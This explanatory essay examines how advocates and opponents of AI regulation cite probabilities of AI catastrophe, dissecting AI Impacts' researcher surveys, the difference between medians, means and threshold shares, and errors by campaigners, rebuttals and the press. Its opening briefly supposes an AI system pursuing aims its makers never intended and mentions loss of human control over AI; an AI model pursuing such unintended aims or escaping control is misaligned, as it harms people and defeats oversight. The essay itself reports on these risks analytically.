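# How advocates and opponents of AI regulation choose which catastrophe probabilities to cite

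## What a catastrophe probability states and how one survey yields many numbers

Some AI researchers and some heads of AI companies think that artificial intelligence could one day cause a disaster for all of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses four ways this could happen: an AI system pursues aims that its makers never intended, people use a system to do harm, an organisation runs one carelessly, or rivals rush systems into use for fear of falling behind. Nobody can measure how likely any of this is, but many people have put a number on it. Pollsters collect such numbers from researchers, forecasting websites gather them from their users, and company heads offer them in interviews. Supporters and opponents of AI laws then quote these numbers in their arguments with each other.

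A catastrophe figure is any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, whoever gives it. P(doom) is the informal name for one person's own estimate, where p stands for probability, and people often give it without a date or a definition of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the scenarios people count as "doom" vary, though they generally include human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

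A listener learns very little from "10 per cent" alone. To understand a catastrophe figure, the listener also needs to know the event, the time window, any condition the respondents had to assume, who the respondents were, and the statistic that sums up their answers. The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 5 per cent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That description includes the event, window, people and statistic, and the forecasters had no special condition to assume. But the event covers extinction from any cause. AI accounted for about 3 of the 5 percentage points, so a speaker who quotes the 5 per cent as the risk from AI changes the event and overstates the probability by about two thirds.

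### The event and the window

Extinction has the strictest definition. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as no living member of the species remaining, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This need not kill anyone, and people could stay numerous and well off throughout. It could also happen gradually, without an initial disaster, as institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems.

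Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. The best-known wording comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some of them for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10 per cent may assign nearly all of that to futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered. A journalist who shortens the event to "extinction" is therefore describing a narrower event, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10 per cent applies to it.

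"Catastrophe" is looser still. People use it for extinction, for severe disempowerment, and for disasters that humanity would recover from, such as an engineered epidemic or a long economic breakdown. In that usage, "catastrophe" includes everything in "extinction or severe disempowerment", which in turn includes extinction. But a speaker who has only sudden disasters in mind leaves out a slow and bloodless loss of control, so their "catastrophe" covers only some cases of severe disempowerment.

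When a catastrophe probability is cited, readers can easily mistake which event it refers to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that he saw perhaps a 10 to 25 per cent chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. His estimate combined failures of the AI model itself with failures of people, organisations and states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the remark beside a list of estimates for human extinction through loss of control over superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). That event is much narrower than Amodei's, so a reader who looks only at the percentages will wrongly take his figure as an estimate of extinction risk.

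If every case of A is also a case of B, B is at least as likely as A, because its probability is that of A plus that of any cases of B that are not A. A person who gives 2 per cent to extinction and 3 per cent to severe disempowerment with humans still alive must therefore give 5 per cent to "extinction or severe disempowerment". If she gives a further 10 per cent to disasters from which humanity recovers, her figure for "catastrophe", which covers all three outcomes, is 15 per cent. An advocate of regulation could quote her at 15 per cent and an opponent at 2 per cent without either misreporting her.

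A person's probability of extinction before 2100 cannot be lower than their probability of extinction before 2050, because an extinction before 2050 is also one before 2100. A question with no date has the longest window, so the answer to it cannot be lower than either. Two people who say "3 per cent by 2050" and "8 per cent by 2100" may therefore agree completely.

A consistent person cannot give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and neither can the median of one group whose members answer both questions consistently. The medians of two different groups can come out in that order. AI Impacts put its general question to some respondents and, to others, a narrower one limited to disasters that result from a human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the general question and 10 per cent for the narrower one. No respondent was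 inconsistent, since none saw both questions. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture.

### Conditions, and the people who answer

A conditional estimate is the probability of an event if some condition holds. Suppose a person thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if legislators pass no new law on AI and 5 per cent if they do, and that a law is as likely to pass as not. Her unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 per cent. All three figures are her view, but someone who quotes the 30 without the "if" overstates her overall estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

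For a debate about regulation, the gap between her 30 and her 5 matters most, because it is her estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk. The 17.5 alone doesn't show this, since someone who put the risk at 17.5 per cent with or without a law would give the same overall figure and have no reason, on this ground, to want one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study of forecasts of when AI will match people at most valuable work. They note that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast of a 20 per cent chance about whether a given action would change that chance.

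In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees at a Harvard talk by Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results. Attendees answered AI Impacts' general question with an added sentence telling them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who filled in both questionnaires was between 40 and 60 per cent. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who answered without the added condition, had a median of 5 per cent.

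Kestin and Soares list differences other than the audience that could also have contributed to that gap: the added condition, the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, and the use of answer ranges instead of a free number. The ranges matter because the lowest was "under 5 per cent", so people who saw no risk at all had no way to say so. After the talk and the discussion, the same people's median was between 60 and 80 per cent, so it had moved by a whole range in one evening. This is a reason to want a survey's date and setting as well as a description of who took part.

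### Ten answers and five headlines

The statistic is the part that speakers most easily leave out, and an invented survey shows why it matters. Ten experts state the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent.

The median is the middle answer. Ten answers have two in the middle, the fifth and the sixth, and both are 5, so the median is 5 per cent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 per cent. A threshold share is the percentage of respondents whose estimate is at or above a chosen level. Four of the ten gave at least 10 per cent, six gave at least 5, and two gave zero.

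| Statistic | Value | A headline it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Typical expert sees a one-in-twenty risk |
| Mean | 16.3% | Experts put the risk at about one in six, on average |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | Four experts in ten see a one-in-ten chance or worse |
| Share giving at least 5% | 60% | Most experts see at least a 5 per cent chance |
| Share giving 0% | 20% | One expert in five sees no risk at all |

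All the headlines are true and describe the same ten people. A reader who saw only the last would think the experts disagreed about whether there is any danger, while one who saw only the mean would think the profession expected about a one-in-six chance of catastrophe.

The mean is so far above the median because one expert said 80, which is nearly half of the total of 163. If this expert had said 30, the mean would have dropped to 11.3 and the median would not have changed. The median has a weakness too, because it depends entirely on the answers near the middle. If the two experts who said 5 had both said 10, the median would have doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean would have risen only to 17.3.

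The share of experts who meet a threshold depends on whether the writer counts answers equal to it. Four experts gave *at least* 10 per cent, but only three gave *more than* 10 per cent, so the share is either 40 or 30 per cent. Because people like round numbers, several answers will often fall exactly on a round threshold. This can also make two seemingly opposed claims true. Six of the ten experts gave 5 per cent or more and six gave 5 per cent or less, because two gave exactly 5 per cent. A writer could therefore correctly say "most experts think the risk is at least 5 per cent" or "most experts think the risk is at most 5 per cent".

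Real answers are spread out in much the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 5 and a mean of 16.2. Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their answers were close together, so the median (10.0) and the mean (10.2) were nearly equal. Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgments, since they probably echo published polls, but they show how the choice of statistic affects a comparison. The models' median is twice the researchers', while their mean is well below the researchers' mean. A writer could therefore use this paper to claim either that chatbots are more worried than AI experts or that they are less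 worried.

### Why people quote the figures, and why nobody can check them

A small probability of a very large loss can justify a costly law, so the size of the probability seems important to the debate. *The Economics of p(doom)*, an economics paper, takes estimates for its growth scenarios from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. These estimates can't be checked against past cases, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has ever happened. A weather forecaster who says "10 per cent chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how many were wet, but if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Years without a catastrophe hardly help to show which estimate is better. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, a person who says 1 per cent and a person who says 10 per cent are both more than 98 per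 cent confident that the next ten years will pass without one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the AI Impacts survey, that there are no established methods for making such judgments well. Some critics go further and argue, as one essay's title puts it, that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

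### Error, defensible choice, selective citation

No one can show that 5 or 16 per cent is the right answer, so a fair way to judge a speaker is to check whether the quoted figure matches its source and to check what the speaker left out.

An error is a statement that the source does not support. "Four in ten experts expect AI to cause a catastrophe" would be an error about the invented survey, because those four gave a chance of at least 10 per cent and only one of them thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. It is also an error to change the event, drop a condition, or turn a share of people into a probability ("a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe").

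Citing a figure is defensible if it is true and the speaker has a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on which side it helps. A few extreme answers barely affect the median, which comes closest to what people mean by a typical view. The mean is the probability a listener should hold if she has no idea which expert to trust and would be equally willing to adopt any of their views. The share of experts whose estimates reach a threshold suits a listener who has already decided that she would want a law at, say, a 10 per cent risk.

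Selective citation means citing a true figure while omitting a fact from the same source that would weaken the speaker's conclusion. An opponent of regulation who says "one expert in five sees no risk at all" to argue that experts dismiss the danger omits that six in ten gave at least 5 per cent. An advocate who says "experts put the risk at 16 per cent" to argue that the ordinary expert is alarmed omits the median of 5 per cent. The same 16.3 per cent figure is defensible if the speaker adds that a few high answers pull it up, or uses it only to say that experts as a group do not regard the risk as negligible.

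Readers can usually tell whether a statement is an error by checking the source. Choosing between the other two labels takes judgment, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree, since no speaker can recite a whole survey. None of the labels implies a motive. A politician may repeat a number in good faith after earlier retellings dropped its date, its condition and part of the event it describes.

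## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction

In the spring of 2023, people who wanted to slow AI development repeatedly claimed that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran between 12 June and 3 August 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice since, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, so the 2022 result is out of date. The claim is still a good test case because both it and its best-known rebuttal contain mistakes that anyone can check against the survey.

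### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17 per cent. Much of the questionnaire dealt with timing, such as when a machine would be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. Three questions dealt with very bad outcomes.

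AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, defined as machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst effect was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. Nearly half of respondents (48 per cent) gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

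Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad effect in that question, so a respondent who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship could have counted that too. The answers are also conditional on machines of this kind existing. If a researcher thinks there is an even chance that they ever will, and a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad effect if they do, her unconditional probability of a disaster by that route is 5 per cent.

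To find out what people had meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts added two questions that were not in its 2016 survey. Both concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group of respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and a different group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. Grace and colleagues later published how many people answered each question.

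| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Fewer than half |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | About half |

The entry "fewer than half" follows from the median. If the middle answer of 149 is 5 per cent, at most 74 people gave a higher figure. The true share could still be just under half.

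The narrower question, about control, may have the higher median because it names a cause. AI Impacts suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent. Presumably few respondents answered 7 per cent, so a handful of different answers could have moved the median from one value to the other.

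AI Impacts also noted on the results page that a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked a similar but not identical question, had found a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. Neither side made much of this number.

### How the slogan lost its details

A forum summary, *2022 AI expert survey results*, labels the answers on extinction and disempowerment "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The two figures are medians from groups who answered different questions, not the range of a single estimate. "Doom" also covers futures in which people are disempowered but everybody lives.

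Tristan Harris, a founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the social harms of technology, made the figure a main argument of a popular talk. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) quotes the version on Harris's website, that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". The mention of control shows that the source is the question with 162 answers. The website attributes the belief to "AI researchers" instead of the people who responded, and omits severe disempowerment, which the question also covered.

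Dropping disempowerment is an error because it changes the event, and the share of the 162 respondents who would have given 10 per cent to extinction alone might be much lower than half. Writing "researchers" instead of "respondents" is more defensible. Pollsters routinely generalise from the voters they reached to all voters, which is fair if the people who answer resemble those who don't. But a listener can't judge that without knowing that 83 per cent of those invited didn't answer.

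Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10 per cent or more. His sentence doesn't match any of the three questions. He made the same two changes as Harris and also left out control, so it reads like the general question about AI advances, where the median was 5 per cent and fewer than half gave 10 per cent or more. He may instead have rounded up the 48 per cent, in which case he turned an example of an extremely bad outcome into the outcome itself and dropped the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

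A New York Times essay of 24 March 2023, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), described the event more carefully, mentioning severe disempowerment in brackets, but misdescribed the respondents. It said that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered questions about AI risk, and that "half of those surveyed" gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The survey had 738 respondents, counting everyone who answered any part of it. Only 311 answered either of the questions about extinction or disempowerment, and the half comes from the 162 who answered the one about control, less than a quarter of the total. AI Impacts also did not select people for working at leading companies. Anyone with a paper at either conference could be on its list, whether they worked in industry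 or at a university.

Harris signed the essay, so he has put his name to versions of the claim with and without disempowerment. The omission may only be the usual effect of shortening a sentence for a website, but it shows how easily even people who know the source can leave out the broader event.

All of these speakers also left out the median of 5 per cent for the general question. Many campaigners fear loss of control most, which is a decent reason to prefer the control question. But the general question covers every way AI could bring about the same outcome, and its median, on the same page, was half as high. A speaker who cites only the control question to show how worried researchers are is citing selectively, because the omitted result would make researchers look less worried.

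### The aeroplane

Harari and colleagues opened their essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 per cent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. Many people remember this comparison better than the survey. Harari and colleagues argued that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. They pointed out that drug companies can't sell a medicine without safety checks, and called on world leaders to buy time so that institutions could catch up.

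The plane comparison changes the meaning of the figure in several ways. A crash that kills everyone corresponds to extinction, but the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human control that people survive. The engineers are judging a plane they have built, while the researchers were guessing about machines that didn't exist. The flight is boarding now, but AI Impacts put no date on any of the three questions, so a respondent might have had in mind a disaster several centuries away.

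The plane analogy also leaves out what the passenger stands to gain. In the five-way question, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance to an extremely good effect and 5 per cent to an extremely bad one, and the means were 24 and 14 per cent. A fairer comparison might be a risky operation, which a patient could sensibly accept if the alternative were bad enough. Harari and colleagues mention possible cures for cancer and solutions to the climate crisis later in the essay, but argue that such benefits won't matter if the foundations of society collapse.

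Sundin objects that superintelligence, unlike an aeroplane, does not exist even as a blueprint. He writes that asking AI researchers about its risks is like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as an engineering estimate, but it gives little reason for calm, because it weakens the low answers as much as the high ones.

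Almost nobody would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and most people would refuse at 1 per cent, so the essay's plane comparison would have been just as frightening with the lower median. The case for caution therefore depends much more on whether AI development resembles boarding a plane than on whether half of the researchers said 10 per cent.

### The 4 per cent rebuttal

Sundin published his rebuttal on 9 May 2023, and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended it on Twitter the next day. Its main point is that the control question had a response rate of 4 per cent (3.8 before rounding), because only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted answered it. Sundin added that only 22 per cent of the survey's 738 respondents answered the question.

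Sundin's arithmetic is correct, but it counts people who never saw the question as having declined to answer it. AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, and explained this on its results page nine months before Sundin wrote. If a pollster sorted 1,000 voters at random into 20 groups of 50 and asked each group a different question, Sundin's method would give each question a response rate of 5 per cent, even if everyone answered.

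The response rate for a question near the end of the survey is better estimated by the share of invited people who got that far. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents finished the 2022 survey, which is 12.5 per cent of the 4,271 people invited. They also report that over 90 per cent of those who saw any given question answered it, so the rate for a late question is between about 11 and 13 per cent. The usual figure of 17 per cent is therefore a little too high, and Sundin's 4 per cent is about a third of what it should be.

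He was right on several other points. The slogan used the question with the higher median, Harari and colleagues had the wrong number of people, and authors at two conferences are not a representative sample of AI researchers. He was also right that respondents expected more good than harm. Of the 559 people who answered the five-way question, 110 put the chance of an extremely good effect at 50 per cent or more, and 50 put the chance of an extremely bad one that high.

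Sundin recommended the five-way question because more people had answered it, and he listed its medians and averages. But he did not mention that 48 per cent of those respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad effect, assuming that high-level machine intelligence arrives. That is nearly the share he was trying to refute, and it does not depend on the 162 answers. One of his headings also changes the claim to "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", leaving out the 10 per cent, which no one he quotes had said.

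His summary that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one is also imprecise. It compares the 110 who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 per cent chance with the 50 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. At least 399 of the 559 respondents, about seven in ten, gave neither extreme as much as 50 per cent.

Sundin counts exactly 81 of 162 people who answered 10 per cent or more to the control question, which is only just half. AI Impacts reports a median of 10 per cent, which would normally require at least 82 such answers, so one of the two numbers is probably slightly off or rounded. Either way, if a couple of people had answered differently, the accurate wording would have been "nearly half".

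### What random assignment settles

Katja Grace, who leads the survey at AI Impacts, answered the charge at length on 31 October 2025 without naming Sundin. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that respondents seldom skipped questions. The small numbers arose because the software randomly assigned people to different versions of a question. She concedes that the 2022 write-up was terse and that this may have helped the misunderstanding spread.

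The complaint about 4 per cent fails because AI Impacts chose at random who saw the control question. The 162 should therefore resemble the other respondents, apart from sampling error. There was a small exception for people who had taken an earlier survey. AI Impacts gave them the questions they had seen before, to compare their answers over time. This is unlikely to have skewed the result, because the extinction questions were new in 2022 and the earlier selections had also been random.

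With 162 answers, a share of 50 per cent has a margin of sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share among researchers who would answer such a survey could easily have been 43 or 57 per cent.

Grace takes most of her figures from the 2023 survey and says that the others were very similar, but more people left the 2022 survey early. In 2023, 95 per cent of respondents finished, so the opinions of those who left could hardly affect the result. In 2022, only 73 per cent finished. If everyone who left early that year would have given the control question less than 10 per cent, the share giving at least 10 per cent would fall from 50 per cent to 0.73 × 50, or about 36 per cent. If they would all have given 10 per cent or more, it would rise to about 64 per cent.

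Neither extreme is likely, judging by the number of answers at each stage. The five-way question was the first to mention extinction. If AI Impacts meant every respondent to receive it in 2022, as it did in 2023, then 179 of the 738 left without answering it. Since 536 people finished, only about 23 of the 559 who did answer can have left afterwards. So most of those who left did so before or at the first mention of extinction. Some of the 179 may have left on that page, or grown impatient with the preceding questions about runaway technological progress, but the totals don't show how many did either.

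The order of the questions raises a different doubt. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts published, the extinction questions come after a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a highly capable AI system might cause harm by pursuing its task too well. People who have just read an argument for a danger may rate the danger higher. The published file doesn't show which respondents saw both the passage and the extinction questions, so we can't tell whether this happened or how large the effect was. Assigning the versions of the questions at random doesn't remove the effect if most people in each group read the passage first.

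Randomly sorting the people who responded also reveals nothing about the 3,500 or so who didn't. Critics of the later surveys, such as Margaret Mitchell in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, have raised this non-response bias, and Grace has answered both that charge and a separate one about the survey's funding. In 2022, she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and all drew similar response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

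Grace partly agrees with critics of the slogan's wording. She writes that it isn't clear how much of respondents' probability was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because several people wrote in about other dangers. She thinks the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, since permanent disempowerment would be about as bad. But she accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead people if many respondents had something else in mind, because "extinction" may suggest different causes from the ones they feared.

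## The 2023 and 2024 surveys: 5, 10, 16 or 18 per cent

The slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction was based on 162 answers. In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated its survey, and 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, up from 149 in the earlier survey. Small numbers were no longer a good reason to dismiss the result. But AI Impacts had also added a question, so it now asked about the worst outcomes in four ways, which gave speakers more figures to choose from.

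### The questions and the answers

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 (15 per cent) of the remaining 18,459 researchers responded.

Nearly all respondents answered the five-way question from 2022 about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Each person also received one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. Half answered the general question about AI advances, a quarter answered the one about human inability to control AI, and a quarter answered a new version of the general question with a 100-year limit.

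AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives matching rounded figures. AI Impacts wrongly describes this in its own notice as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, as the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

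| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: "extremely bad" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023: extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| 2023: the same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023: the same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
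| 2024: extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | about 750, if split as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% | About half or more |
| 2024: all three extinction questions together | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Two of the shares for 2023 are ranges. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on which of the three extinction questions they received. Two of the questions had medians of 5 per cent, so their shares lie between 41.2 and 50 per cent, and the highest share must belong to the third question, about control.

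### What each side can take from 2023

An advocate of regulation can accurately report that 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control, and that the mean estimate was 19.4 per cent. An opponent can just as accurately report that the median answer to three of the four questions was 5 per cent, that the mean probability given to an extremely bad effect fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, and that 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

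The 68.3 per cent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad would include someone who gave 60 per cent to good outcomes and 40 per cent to human extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 48.4 per cent of these optimists gave an extremely bad effect at least a 5 per cent chance. They make up 33 per cent of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484). Since 57.8 per cent of all respondents gave an extremely bad effect at least a 5 per cent chance, more than half of those who did so were optimists. An opponent of regulation who uses the 68 per cent to show that researchers dismiss the danger is therefore citing selectively. An advocate who presents the remaining third as people who see nothing good in AI has a similar problem, because 58.6 per cent of the pessimists gave an extremely good effect at least a 5 per cent chance.

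Two results in the table also seem inconsistent, which affects how far readers can rely on any single row. The first question covers about as much as the second, probably more, and its assumption about high-level machine intelligence should raise the estimate. Yet its mean is 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the second. AI Impacts assigned the second question at random, so a difference between the two groups can't explain the gap.

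The format may explain much of the gap. People who have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes will probably give less to the worst one than people who are asked about it alone. Some respondents may also think that a permanent loss of human control would be less than extremely bad. Grace and colleagues treat the answers as close and take this as a sign that most of the probability on "extremely bad" was for extinction or severe disempowerment. That fits the medians and, more loosely, the threshold shares, but it fits the means less well, since one is nearly twice the other. Anyone who cites the mean of 16 per cent should know that much the same researchers gave a mean of 9 per cent for a similar risk when asked in another way.

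Only the 100-year question set a time limit. Its mean answer was 14.4 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the version without one. If the groups answering the two questions were perfectly alike, about nine-tenths of the average researcher's probability would fall within the century after the survey. But with samples of this size, chance could account for the whole difference. The 100 years ran to 2123, so no one was asked for a probability by 2100.

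### How reporters retold the 5 per cent

According to Scientific American, headlines in early January 2024 all made some version of the claim that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure is the median answer, not an opinion that researchers share. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents said 19 per cent or more. The headlines also left out severe disempowerment, which the question covered along with extinction.

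IFLScience, a popular science site, described the event correctly but called 5 per cent the "mean prediction". That was the median, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The error makes researchers look less worried, so a taste for alarming numbers can't explain it. Many reporters presumably treat "median", "mean" and "average" as synonyms, but these answers were so skewed that the mean was about three times the median.

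Readers can also mistake a probability for a head count and conclude that 5 per cent of researchers are worried. But 57.8 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad effect at least a 5 per cent chance. An academic paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), makes a similar mistake about the survey's dates. It reports that, when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, "10% answered 2026". AI Impacts publishes the year by which its pooled forecast reaches a 10 per cent probability, which was 2027 in the 2023 survey. That year does not show how many respondents gave a particular date.

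VentureBeat appears to have made the reverse change, presenting the view of some respondents as the view of the whole group. It listed "at least a 10% chance" among the things that respondents said, next to their pooled forecasts for automation, but only 38 to 51 per cent of them gave that answer, depending on the question.

Other outlets led with that share. DailyAI reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as severe as human extinction. This is accurate and closely follows the paper's abstract. But a reader who doesn't know the survey will take the range for a margin of error around one result, when it covers the results of four different questions. The lowest figure came from the five-way question and the highest from the question about control.

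The abstract may explain this choice. It gives the range but neither the median nor the mean for extinction or severe disempowerment, so a reporter who read only the abstract could not have written the 5 per cent headline. The longer summary by AI Impacts gives both figures, stating that the median respondents gave 5 per cent or more and that a third to a half of participants gave 10 per cent or more.

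AI Impacts itself was inconsistent about whether the threshold was "over" or "at least" 10 per cent. In a Twitter post reproduced by DailyAI, it wrote that "about a third to a half give over 10%". The body of the paper also uses "a greater than 10% chance" in one sentence, although the abstract uses "at least". The median shows that "at least" is correct. The question about control had 661 answers with a median of 10 per cent, so the 331st answer from the bottom was 10, and at most 330 people, or 49.9 per cent, can have given more than that. The reported share of 51.4 per cent must therefore include the people who answered exactly 10.

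The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters because many respondents chose exactly 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* repeats the stricter version, reporting that "roughly 40%" of respondents gave a ">10% chance of catastrophic outcomes". It also describes the event more loosely, as "catastrophic". Neither change looks deliberate, and anyone who relied on the AI Impacts post would have made the same mistake about the threshold.

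Press coverage could be both brief and accurate. Time's short profile *Katja Grace* reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes. This includes the threshold, the share of respondents and the whole event. Gizmodo reported the extinction result alongside the dangers that worried respondents most. More than 80 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading misinformation, and a majority were similarly concerned about authoritarian rulers and engineered viruses. The story showed that extinction was one worry among several, which the 5 per cent headline leaves out.

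### Leaving out severe disempowerment

The researchers who ran the survey were the first to shorten the description of the event to "human extinction". Grace and colleagues head one section of their paper "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and describe a table of results as estimates of that probability. The table also gives the full wording of each question, but someone who reads only the headline won't see it. When IT Brew (2024), using the same short form as the paper, asked Grace whether "this '5%' human extinction stat" was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news".

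As in 2022, the answers don't show how much of the probability was for extinction alone. The comparison with the five-way question doesn't settle this, because it suggests at most that "extremely bad" meant extinction or severe disempowerment to most respondents.

As an estimate of extinction alone, 5 per cent is therefore too high or at best exact, and so is any expected death toll calculated from it. Multiplying 5 per cent by eight billion people to get 400 million expected deaths treats every future in which people survive without power as one in which they all die.

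The missing words also affect what a law should try to prevent. An advocate who wants limits on systems that could help someone build a biological weapon is worried about sudden mass death. A gradual handover of decisions to machines calls for other measures, such as rules on which decisions a government or a bank may automate. If researchers assign most of their probability to the gradual handover, a figure quoted in support of a law to prevent sudden mass death is partly about a different danger. Even if Grace is right that permanent disempowerment would be about as bad as extinction, the two could still need different laws.

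An opponent could also misuse the wording by claiming that researchers gave no view on extinction because they were never asked about it. They were asked about an event that includes extinction, and many gave that event a high probability. The phrase in AI Impacts' own summary, "human extinction or similar", is short enough for a headline and would have prevented most of this misuse.

### Wording, funding and the people who did not answer

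Scientific American criticised the survey under a title accusing it of exaggeration, and warned that it "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". The criticism concerns how AI Impacts worded its questions, who funded the work, and who chose to respond.

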